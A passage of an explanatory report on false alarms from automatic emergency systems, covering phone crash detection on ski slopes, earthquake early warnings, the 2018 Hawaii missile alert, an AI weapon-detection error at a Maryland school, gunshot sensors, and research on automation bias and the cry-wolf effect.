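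Those rates would be poor for deciding whether to send an alarm, but the car has already called, and the estimate helps the rescue service choose whom to send. Japan's D-Call Net, which began trials in 2015, uses such an estimate to alert hospitals that can send a doctor by helicopter. A high estimate can bring the doctor sooner, but a dispatcher would be wrong to hold back an ambulance because of a low one, since it is weak evidence that everybody is all right.

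### What phones and watches measure

A phone has no airbag to rely on, so Apple's crash detection, introduced with the iPhone 14 in 2022, combines five kinds of readings, according to The Colorado Sun. The accelerometer measures the jolt, and the gyroscope measures rotation. GPS can show a sudden loss of speed, the barometer a change in cabin pressure as airbags inflate, and the microphone a loud noise. No single reading is strong evidence of a crash, so the software looks for a combination typical of one. Apple developed it with data from crash laboratories, real crashes and, by the company's account, more than a million hours of driving and crash records.

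According to MacRumors, in early 2023 the phone or watch then showed an alert for ten seconds. If the owner did nothing, it sounded an alarm and vibrated or tapped for another ten seconds before calling the emergency services and playing a recorded message.

Fall detection on watches allows more time and takes movement into account. According to Apple's instructions, its watch waits for an answer while the wearer is moving. If the wearer stays still for about a minute, it begins a 30-second countdown and then calls. When Google's Pixel Watch gained fall detection in 2023, it sounded an alarm after about 30 seconds without movement and called after roughly another minute without a response. The extra time is reasonable because a fall at home is less likely than a car crash to cause bleeding that kills within minutes. The movement rule matters more because people who don't notice the alert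 can still show, by moving, that they are probably well.

Fall detectors do much better in laboratories than in daily life. Laboratory volunteers fall onto mats, usually from standing and in a few set directions, whereas a frail person may slide down a wall or grab at a chair. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average the methods detected 57% of the falls, and the best detected 83%. During one day of monitoring for each of three people prone to falls, the methods produced between 3 and 85 false alarms. These were research methods using a single body-worn sensor, so the figures don't apply to current watches. They do show why a maker's results with simulated falls are a poor guide to how a watch will perform on an 85-year-old.

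Crash detection on phones has also helped rescue people. A Finnish rescue worker told Mesimäki and colleagues about a motorcyclist who left the road and could not call for help. The rider's iPhone detected the crash and sent its location, and crews quickly found the rider, who survived. The same worker described another motorcyclist who ended up in bushes beside a bend, where searchers at first failed to see them. Finnish motorcycles had no eCall, so a phone was the only automatic alarm either rider could have had. These are single cases, and nobody has published even a rough calculation for phones of the kind that exists for eCall.

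### The ski season of 2022 and 2023

The iPhone 14 went on sale in September 2022, and that winter automated calls became a problem for call centres near ski resorts. The dispatch centre in Pitkin County, Colorado, received 15 to 20 a day from the county's four ski areas. Vail received about 20 a day and Grand County 20 to 30. On one weekend in mid-December, dispatchers in Summit County dealt with 71 crash notifications from skiers' phones and watches, none of which involved an emergency. MacRumors lists similar reports from ski areas in Utah, New York, Pennsylvania, Minnesota and British Columbia.

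Each automated call took time to resolve. In Summit County, dispatchers rang the phone back, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. Pitkin County usually had only one or two people answering 911, and they sometimes put callers with known emergencies on hold to take automated calls. The centre's director said that watches had helped his staff reach fallen hikers and residents, but that no automated call from the slopes had yet involved a real emergency.

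Vail had one real case that December, when two people who had been in a car crash had their phones call at the same moment. At 20 calls a day, that is one genuine incident in a week of about 140 calls, if there were no others. The phones' software correctly detected the type of accident Apple designed it for, but it also classed many falls on snow as car crashes.

Summit County's sheriff said Apple had told him in the autumn that it had completed an update to reduce crash-detection calls, but he saw no change. Pitkin County's director expected a further fix in the first quarter of 2023. Apple later said it had adjusted crash detection in iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, both released before the end of 2022. It also sent four employees to watch Summit County's dispatchers work for a day.

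Summit County still received 185 of these calls between 13 and 22 January, or about 18 a day, close to the 20 a day that the sheriff had reported in December. The update may still have helped, because many owners had probably not installed it and the slopes may have been busier in January. Apple made further changes to crash detection in iOS 16.3.1 and 16.4 in February and March 2023. It did not publish before-and-after rates for any of these updates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one helped.

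### Why the countdown failed on the slopes

Each of those phones gave its owner a chance to cancel the call, but a countdown only works if the person notices it. Apple's alarm suited a driver sitting in a car that had just stopped. A skier who falls often sets off again within seconds, and can easily miss twenty seconds of noise and vibration while wearing a helmet, with wind in their ears and the phone under a padded jacket.

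The call centres received only the alerts that skiers did not cancel during the countdown. If a thousand skiers a day set off the alert and 980 cancelled it, dispatchers would still have received 20 false calls. Apple presumably knows the real proportion of cancelled alerts but has not published it. The Colorado figures therefore don't show that a countdown is useless, or that phones without one would have made only a few more false calls.

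Padded jackets also made it harder for dispatchers to reach skiers by ringing back. The phone was in the same pocket, so its owner missed the ringing for the same reason as the alarm. A second check adds little if it fails whenever the first one does. Calling the ski patrol worked better because it did not depend on the skier hearing anything, although it took up more people's time.

Silence is useful evidence of injury after a car crash, but it was much weaker evidence for skiers. Suppose that 95% of badly injured skiers fail to respond, but so do 90% of those who are fine. Silence then multiplies the odds of an emergency by 0.95/0.90, an increase of about 6%. With those response rates, a countdown would delay the call and give the dispatcher little information.

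A longer countdown would help only if it made skiers more likely to notice it, perhaps on a chairlift where they might take out their phones. Treating movement as a response to the countdown seems more promising. A hard jolt followed by two minutes of smooth descent is good evidence that the phone's owner is skiing, and Apple's fall detection already holds back its automatic call while the wearer moves. But some injured people move too. A dazed driver may wander along a motorway, and Finnish rescue workers report that motorcyclists full of adrenaline have done this. A device could reasonably delay the call or require stronger evidence of a crash when it detects movement, but letting movement cancel the alarm outright would be risky.

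The countdown also compensated for a fault in the trigger. A million hours of driving and crash data can show how rarely ordinary driving resembles a crash, but not how often skiing does. When people take a detector into an activity missing from its training data, its false-alarm rate there is unknown until it is tested or the calls arrive. Apple could have measured the rate beforehand by sending employees skiing with test phones. If it did, it has not published the results.

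### Festivals, pockets and recent reports

Dancing, like skiing, can trigger false calls. At the Download Festival in Leicestershire, watches mistook energetic dancing for a crash and made more than 700 false calls to 999, according to Highways News' *VESOS highlights emergency false alarm identification solutions*. More than 75,000 people attended, which works out to roughly one call per 100 people, although some watches may have called more than once. The article quotes VESOS, which sells software for filtering such calls and so has an interest in the problem. Loud music would hide an alarm at least as well as a ski jacket, and dancers may not feel a tap on the wrist.

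Festival-goers were asked to turn their watches off, but emergency services still received automatic calls. Dispatchers in Colorado also hoped that skiers would switch off crash detection. This remedy depends on thousands of people remembering to change a setting, and then to change it back before they drive home. If they forget to change it back, their devices may not call for help after a real crash. Having crash detection turn back on automatically after a day would avoid much of that risk.

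Britain's surge of silent 999 calls from Android phones in 2023 came from accidental button presses. The phones could call the emergency services when someone pressed the side button several times in quick succession, and people did this unintentionally while handling the phone or carrying it in a pocket. As with a driver who presses the SOS button by mistake, the sensors were not at fault, so better crash detection would not have prevented the calls. The remedy was to make the gesture harder to perform by accident.

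Later reports from call centres often combine all these sources. Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025), a German trade magazine's summary of news agency reports, says that control centres in Bavaria put the false-alarm rate for automatic emergency calls above 90%. It attributes much of this to phones and watches. The centre in Augsburg received about 350 eCalls in 2024, more than 75% of them false. The percentage is high, but 350 calls a year is less than one a day, and the festival in Leicestershire produced twice as many in a few days.

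The Finnish dispatchers interviewed in late 2024 and early 2025 said they received many false eCalls but did not yet consider the number a problem, though some expected it to become one. Rescue workers, who have to drive to the calls that dispatchers cannot resolve, were more concerned. One described a crew that searched a busy city street for a crashed car and learned only later that the car was still being driven.

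## Does having a person check first prevent false alarms?

The skiers whose phones called 911 had a chance to cancel, but most of them probably never noticed the alert. Many alarm systems instead have a trained person on duty, with a screen and a telephone, check the sensor's alarm before it reaches rescuers. That person should catch more false alarms than the skiers did, but in some emergencies there is no time to check, and in other cases the person has let a false alarm through or even caused it.

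### Earthquake warnings leave no time for a check

Computers send earthquake warnings to the public without human review. An earthquake produces fast, weak primary waves (P-waves), followed by slower, stronger secondary waves (S-waves), which do most of the damage. Sensors near the source detect the P-waves, and a computer estimates where the earthquake began and how large it is. The warning then reaches distant places before the S-waves do.

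An earthquake's strong waves travel at about 3 to 3.5 kilometres a second, according to *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026). At the higher speed, a system that sends its alert five seconds after an earthquake begins cannot warn anyone within about 18 kilometres, because the shaking has already arrived. Adding ten seconds for human review would extend that radius to about 53 kilometres and make the area without a warning nine times as large. As the delay grew, the people closest to the source, who usually face the worst shaking, would lose their warning first.

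In *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) studied a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California. They found that the longest possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place. A ten-second review would have left some of those places with no warning.

Automatic alerts involve the same choice between speed and certainty. An earthquake may still be growing when the first data arrive, and *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes each second of waiting as a second less of warning. A false alert in Sichuan, China, in August 2026 shows how much a short wait can change. The Institute of Care-life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, sent an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake when the actual magnitude was 4.7. The estimates below come from Global Times'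 *False alarm* (2026), and the distances assume that seismic waves travel 3.5 kilometres a second and ignore the earthquake's depth.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Distance the strong waves had travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 18 km |
| 6 | 6.4 | 21 km |
| 7 | 3.7 | 25 km |
| 8 | 4.1 | 28 km |
| 16 | 3.9 | 56 km |

Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic. In a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, though, the same delay would leave people in a band seven kilometres wide without a warning, and that band could contain a town. Whether waiting is the better policy depends on how often first estimates drop this sharply this quickly, which can't be determined from a single alert.

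### How often the computers are wrong

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for the West Coast, rarely reports an earthquake that did not happen. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) counted 95 events between October 2019 and September 2023 that the system estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more, the threshold for public alerts. All but one were real earthquakes. Seven counted as false under the system's own rules because no catalogued earthquake matched them closely in place and time, but six of those were real earthquakes that the system had located badly, mostly at the edges of the network.

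That is about 1% false, compared with nearly 97% for emergency beacons. Part of the difference comes from the sensors, since ShakeAlert compares many stations while a beacon may rely on one switch. Another part comes from how a false alert is defined. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* reports that the 41 public alerts sent in the same period were for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage. If an alert were false whenever nobody needed to take cover, most of the 41 might count as false. The Geological Survey set the threshold below the level at which damage is likely because early estimates are sometimes too low.

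Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead of seismometers. When a phone that is lying still detects what may be a P-wave, it sends a signal and its approximate location to a server, which looks for the same pattern across many phones. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (*Science*, 2025) that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. It sent alerts for about 60 of them each month, with about 18 million alerts a month going to phones in 98 countries.

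By March 2024, Google's earthquake warning system had issued alerts for 1,279 events, of which three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and the third came from an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. Without any human review, only about one in 430 was false, so a reviewer would have had very few false alerts to catch.

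The system's more serious errors were underestimates. Geographical reports that when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye in February 2023, the system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. According to The Decoder, the causes included noisy data from unreliable phones and vibration from the system's own weaker alerts, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake. Google says it has fixed these problems.

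Underestimates still occur, however. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, examined a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025. The system detected it in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. They calculated that 90% of the people in the area of at least weak shaking lived where a correct alert arrived in time, and that only about 1% of the people alerted were outside that area.

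The system's strongest alert, which takes over the phone's screen and plays a loud sound, performed much worse. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking. Only 117,000 of them were in places that got this alert, and it arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. Most of the others had already received the milder alert, which reached Istanbul about five seconds before the earthquake did. The magnitude estimate had stopped rising at 6.04, so the system drew too small an area for the strong alert.

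These percentages include residents without a connected Android phone. Among the 67,056 users who answered a survey attached to the alert, 50.5% said it came before the shaking. People who found the alert useful may have been more willing to answer.

Evidence that the warnings save lives is weaker. Simon reports that 11.4 million alerts went out when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela in June 2026, and that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people, while more than 2,000 died. The article gives no calculation for the number saved. The estimate is plausible because some phones gave up to two minutes of warning, but nobody has yet shown how many people the alerts prompted to leave buildings that then collapsed.

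### Five stations and a shared fault

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed source, received alerts.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software combined readings from five seismometers. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned, one was faulty, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The system had safeguards against such signals, but they were insufficient.

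Requiring several stations to agree is a strong check if they fail independently. If each of five such stations had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment, all five would give false readings together about once in a million billion moments. But the three stations near Reno shared a communications fault, so their agreement was little better evidence than one station's reading. Likewise, five people who review the same bad picture do not provide five independent opinions about what happened.

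Given a few minutes, a seismologist could probably have stopped the alert, because a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have shaken other stations and prompted thousands of reports. In the few seconds available, however, the seismologist would have had much the same data as the computer. Even the cancellation took time, and accounts differ on how long. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports that it came several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts the delay at roughly an hour.

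ShakeAlert's threshold provides some protection of its own. In March 2026 the Survey's automatic detection system falsely reported a series of earthquakes in Northern California, with magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8. According to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), no loud alarms sounded on phones this time.

### A check that software could have made

Japan's false earthquake warning of October 2026 is harder to excuse by the need for speed. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Kamchatka, Russia, at about 12:38. At 12:40 the Japan Meteorological Agency warned much of the country to expect the strongest level of shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any on record. The strongest shaking measured in Japan was level 1, the weakest people can feel, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude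 quake alert, transit disrupted*. The agency withdrew the warning eight minutes after issuing it.

The calculation and the warning were fully automatic. Lianhe Zaobao's *日本气象厅称地震乌龙警报源于防误报功能失灵* reports that the program used data from stations about 1,800 kilometres from its estimated source. After an error in 2020, the agency added a rule to exclude stations more than 700 kilometres away. Jiji Press' *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* reports that the rule disappeared during a 2022 system update, and apparently nobody noticed for four years.

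According to UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停*, the first magnitude estimates were between about 6 and 7, close to the truth, before the figure jumped to 9.9. A person watching would surely have been suspicious, but a line of code that compared each estimate with the previous ones and with the largest earthquake ever recorded, magnitude 9.5 in Chile in 1960, would also have flagged the jump. Such a rule must be designed carefully, because real earthquakes do grow and a strict limit on sudden increases could suppress a genuine warning. But it runs in a fraction of a second, so it suits earthquake warnings much better than human review does. People are more useful before the emergency, when they can test whether last year's safeguards still work.

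### Hawaii, January 2018

False alarms can also happen when a person makes the decision, as in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. Phones and broadcasters across the state carried a message that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately and that this was not a drill, although no sensor had detected anything.

Oliveira (2018), a retired brigadier general whom the state assigned to establish the chain of events, reported sixteen days after the alert in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. The events began at 8:05 a.m. during a change of shift, when the midnight shift supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency telephoned the day shift's warning officers to start an unannounced drill, according to MPR News (2018). The supervisor's message contained the words "This is not a drill." It also began and ended with "Exercise, exercise,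 exercise", as Oliveira told Yoshioka (2018), and staff had practised the procedure 26 times before.

One officer concluded that the threat was real and sent the alert at 8:07. The software asked for confirmation, and the officer clicked "yes". A confirmation prompt catches slips, such as choosing the wrong item from a menu, but not mistaken beliefs, because someone who wrongly thinks a missile is coming will still confirm the alert. The Federal Communications Commission found that the officer had acted on a mistaken belief, whereas early reports had blamed a wrong menu choice, which a better screen might have prevented.

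The Commission at first said it was unclear whether the officer had really mistaken the drill for an attack, according to Next TV's *FCC*. It accepted in its final report that the officer had, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Other officers on duty heard the same call and understood it was an exercise, so requiring one of them to agree would very likely have stopped the alert. The agency introduced a two-person rule afterwards.

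The officer also had time for a better check. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, and the agency confirmed with the US military within minutes that nobody had launched one. Asking first would have delayed a real warning by a few minutes, but it would have prevented the false one. That delay would matter in a real attack, but far less than a ten-second delay would in an earthquake.

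Correcting the alert took much longer than confirming it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* says the agency posted its first notice on social media at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert, and did not send a correction through the alert system until 38 minutes after it. The governor knew of the mistake within two minutes but could not post a message for another 17 because he did not know his Twitter password, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Dozens of people knew during those 38 minutes that the alert was false but could not stop it, and the agency had no plan for correcting a false alert.

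### A snack packet in Baltimore County

In October 2025, an AI system watching the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who was outside after football practice. He had been holding an empty crisp packet. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

At least two groups of people had looked at the alert first. Omnilert, which makes the system, said its reviewers had examined the image and passed it to the school district's safety staff within seconds. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's safety department then reviewed the alert, confirmed there was no weapon, and cancelled it. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

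One human check failed and another worked, but the police still came. The department cancelled the alert in the software, but the principal had already seen or heard about it and had a separate way to call for help. A cancellation prevents a false alarm only if it reaches everyone who can act on the original alert. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the process had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the process means only the software and its reviewers, but much less so if it includes what happened to the student.

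There is no public count of the alerts that reviewers correctly discarded, so we can't use this case to estimate how often the system is wrong. The case does show that the number of reviewers is a poor measure of protection. Omnilert's reviewers saw the still image that had misled the software, and a crumpled packet in a dark photograph may look like a gun to a person too. Someone who could watch the next ten seconds of video, or ask a coach standing nearby, would have had evidence the software lacked.

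### What Petrov's judgement can prove

A famous human check on a machine took place on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a Soviet bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

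Yury Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the incident public in the 1990s, so Petrov's word is not the only evidence of the false warning, though it is most of the evidence for his reasoning. According to his account in David Hoffman's 1999 *Washington Post* article, *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*, he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Thirty years after the event, he told the BBC he thought the odds that the warning was real had been about even.

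It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. He had no authority to order a launch. His job was to report, and the decision would have passed through several more senior people who might also have doubted a warning of five missiles. Russian officials have since said that a launch order would have required confirmation from other sources. But September 1983 was a tense month. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the warning, and some of Petrov's superiors might not have stayed calm.

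A single success is weak evidence for human checks in general. Even if reviewers in Petrov's position made the right decision only one time in 20, there would be a 5% chance of success on a single attempt. The story is also famous because he was right. If the five missiles had been real, an officer who dismissed them using the same reasoning would have been just as thoughtful, but the human check would have caused a miss.

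Petrov's reasons are more instructive than the outcome because they did not depend on the satellites. He relied on his understanding of how Americans would plan an attack and on a separate radar system that sunlight on clouds could not set off. American officers used a similar check in November 1979, when data from a training exercise entered the live warning system and showed a large Soviet attack. They consulted the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a missile.

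### A telephone call before the police

Burglar alarms offer evidence from millions of cases a year. An alarm in a house or shop usually sends a signal to a private monitoring centre, where an operator telephones the premises before calling the police. If someone answers and gives the right password, the operator closes the alarm.

Many false alarms still get through. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police published by the US Justice Department, reports that between 94% and 98% of the burglar alarms police attend are false. The share could be that high even if the telephone call prevented most false alarms from reaching the police. Suppose 1,000 alarms go off, 20 of them because of burglars, and that in 600 of the other 980 cases someone who set off the alarm by mistake answers the telephone. The operator then calls the police about the remaining 400. The check has stopped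 61% of the false alarms, but 95% of the alarms the police receive are still false.

The call works best when someone is at home, which is when a burglary is least likely. An unanswered call to an empty house is little help in telling a burglary from a cat walking past a motion sensor. Trade bodies in the alarm industry therefore recommend a second call to a different number, usually the owner's mobile, and say that it substantially reduces police dispatches. They have an interest in the result, but the reasoning is sound, because the owner may know something that can't be learned from the sensor or the first call, such as that a cleaner is due at ten.

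Telephone checks are particularly effective when a person caused the alarm by accident. Dutch operators stop most manual eCalls this way, and they seldom need to make judgements about sensors because the driver can explain what happened.

### Reviewers who listen for gunshots

A person reviewing an alert from gunshot sensors has nobody to telephone. ShotSpotter, the best-known system in the United States, uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts. When several of them pick up a loud bang, software works out the location from the differences in arrival time and classifies the sound. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and decides, normally within a minute, whether to alert the police.

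Two city audits examined what officers found after the reviewers had approved an alert.

| Audit | Alerts | What police found |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), January 2020 to May 2021 | 41,830 with a recorded outcome | Evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 (10.9%) |
| New York City Comptroller (2024), June 2023 | 940 | Confirmed shooting in 122 (13%); unfounded in 47 (5%); unconfirmed in 771 (82%) |

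The company, by contrast, claims an accuracy of 97%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The figures differ so much because the company and the auditors treat unconfirmed alerts differently. The company counts an alert as correct unless the police report an error, and officers who find an empty street have no particular reason to report one. The auditors count an alert as confirmed only if there is evidence. But a person can fire a revolver, which leaves no cartridge cases behind, and drive away, so some of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts must have been real gunfire, though nobody knows how many.

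Neither audit measures what the reviewers contribute, because both include only the alerts that reviewers let through. As with burglar alarms, the share of alerts confirmed may be low even if reviewers filter out thousands of fireworks. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that, by a company estimate, reviewers reversed the software's classification 10% of the time. They therefore don't approve everything, but the estimate doesn't show how often their reversals are right. A city could find out by sending officers to a random sample of the sounds that reviewers rejected, without telling the officers which calls those were.

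The reviewers also have only the recording that the software analysed, and a firework that sounds like a pistol on the recording will often fool them too. They may notice things the software misses, such as children laughing after the bang, but a camera or a witness would give them more information.

### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations, even when they have better evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead an operator to overlook a problem because the machine did not signal it (an error of omission), or to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission).

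Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flying task that included tracking a target and watching several gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. They could therefore have caught all of the aid's mistakes by checking the gauges.

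Students who had the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

The design is strong because the comparison group shows that the events were easy to notice and that the aid itself made people worse at noticing them. Professional reviewers may well do better, since the participants were students with little at stake. The students were also flying at the same time, while a reviewer only has to check alarms. But a reviewer who has seen 200 alerts by the end of a night shift may give each one less attention than a student in an hour-long experiment.

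Adding another person does not necessarily help. In a later study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two made about as many of these errors as people working alone. Making people accountable seems more promising. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance checked the gauges more and made fewer errors. But the effect depends on what people have to justify. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for stopping a real alarm but not for passing a false one will learn to pass nearly everything.

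### When a check adds information

A reviewer is more useful the better they tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alarms are real, and that a reviewer passes all the real ones but also 65% of the false ones, the rate at which students in Skitka's study followed bad advice. About 58 false alarms remain, and the share of real alarms rises only from 10% to 15%. If the reviewer also stops one real alarm by mistake, the check is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, before counting any harm from delay.

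A reviewer who passed only 5% of the false alarms would let four or five through, and about two-thirds of the alarms that got through would be real. The most likely way to reach that rate is to give the reviewer better evidence. Petrov had radar and some knowledge of strategy, and the alarm company's operator can ring the owner. But a person reviewing a still photograph or a two-second recording mostly repeats the software's work and may be influenced by its answer. Hiding that answer until the reviewer has given an opinion would remove some of the influence, though the reviewer would still know that something caused the alert.

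The evidence a reviewer can gather depends on how much time there is. Ten seconds is too long to wait in an earthquake, but three minutes would have been enough to check for a missile over Hawaii. If the time available is known in advance, a designer can set the reviewer a deadline and decide what happens when it passes. Sending the alarm at the deadline works like the countdown with veto, except that the reviewer, not the casualty, can cancel it. A reviewer who does not answer is more likely to be busy than hurt, so their silence, unlike a casualty's, is not evidence that the emergency is real.

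The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the alarm and a way to reach everyone who has received it. Hawaii's officials knew the alert was false long before they had a correction ready to send. In Baltimore County, safety staff cancelled an alert, but the principal then passed it on. A second officer in Hawaii could have prevented the alert, but only if the software had required that officer's agreement before transmitting. That requirement would also block a genuine warning if the second officer were out of the room, so the agency would have to keep two people at their desks on every shift.

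## What do false alarms do to the people who answer them?

When a false alarm gets past every check, someone has to act on it. The response can tie up crews, aircraft and call-takers, put rescuers at some risk, and delay help for callers who really need it. False alarms may also make the same people respond more slowly or less willingly to the next alarm. Few people dispute the direct effects, but the effect on later responses is much more contested because it appears clearly in laboratories but only some of the time outside them.

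### What a call-out uses up

London firefighters attended around 52,000 false alarms from automatic fire alarms between April 2023 and March 2024, or about 142 a day, according to BBC News' *London firefighters to halt automatic alarm callouts*. In its guidance for businesses, London Fire Brigade warns that unnecessary journeys under blue lights put firefighters and the public at risk.

According to Rana Sampson's guide to burglar alarms, US police spent about $1.8 billion a year in the early 2000s answering some 36 million alarms, or $50 each. Taxpayers, including those who don't own an alarm, pay most of this.

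False alarms vary widely in how much staff time they take. Suppose that 95 of every 100 end with a one-minute telephone call, and the other five send out a crew of four for 40 minutes. The calls take 95 person-minutes and the crews take 800, so five alarms account for almost nine-tenths of the time. This service would save more time by resolving one more alarm by telephone instead of sending a crew than by preventing a hundred short calls. Small call centres are an exception, because even short calls can keep people with real emergencies waiting, as they did in Colorado's ski counties.

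### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, studied the indirect effects of false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). According to the science magazine Nautilus, he threatened people with a painful electric shock, then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible. Much of this work concerned fear, which differs from response because a dispatcher can stop feeling alarmed and still send an ambulance.

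In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) measured whether 138 students responded to alarms while working on other tasks. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy, though it seems reasonable. If 25 of 100 alarms are real and someone answers 25 at random, that person will, on average, catch about six real emergencies, miss about 19 and respond needlessly about 19 times. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, the total harm equals about 206 needless responses, compared with 75 for answering every alarm. One in 29 emergency beacon alerts is real, so someone who matched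 that rate would ignore 28 of every 29 real alerts. Rescue services avoid this by requiring staff to treat every alert as real, even when they doubt it.

The students also considered what was at stake. In a summary of Bliss's work published by Taylor & Francis, Neville Stanton and Judy Edworthy report that people responded to highly critical warnings even when the false-alarm rate was quite high. Bliss's dissertation describes the effect of criticality as modest. Still, a distress signal is about as critical as an alarm can be, so the average results may overstate how much false alarms discourage rescuers from responding.

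*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A quarter had no help, and the others had an aid that announced failures and was either perfect, prone to misses or prone to false alarms. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure.

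| Aid | Its errors | Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average response time | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.03 | 0.82 s | |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students with the aid that gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, but took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, although they had no need to watch the gauge then because this aid never missed a failure.

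The groups were small, with eight students in each before one was excluded. Dixon and colleagues also interpret the results as evidence about trust, although they measured only behaviour. A more serious problem for applying the results to distress alarms is that students whose aid missed failures caught 95% of those failures themselves by reading the gauge. A rescue coordination centre has no similar way to detect an emergency on a ship that sends no signal. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms slow people down, but it doesn't show that a beacon should miss more emergencies to avoid false alarms.

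*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) concluded that false alarms affect both how people respond to alarms and whether they relax their precautions when there is no alert. Wiczorek and Meyer found that, when the risk was high, people using a system prone to false alarms checked more often after both alarms and silence. So false alarms may more often waste people's time and attention than make them refuse to respond.

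### Air traffic controllers

The best evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from professionals who could check the alarm themselves. Air traffic controllers' computers warn them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not act on more of their alerts, but there was no evidence that the alerts they 
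did not act on were true, or that they responded more slowly. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), notes that controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

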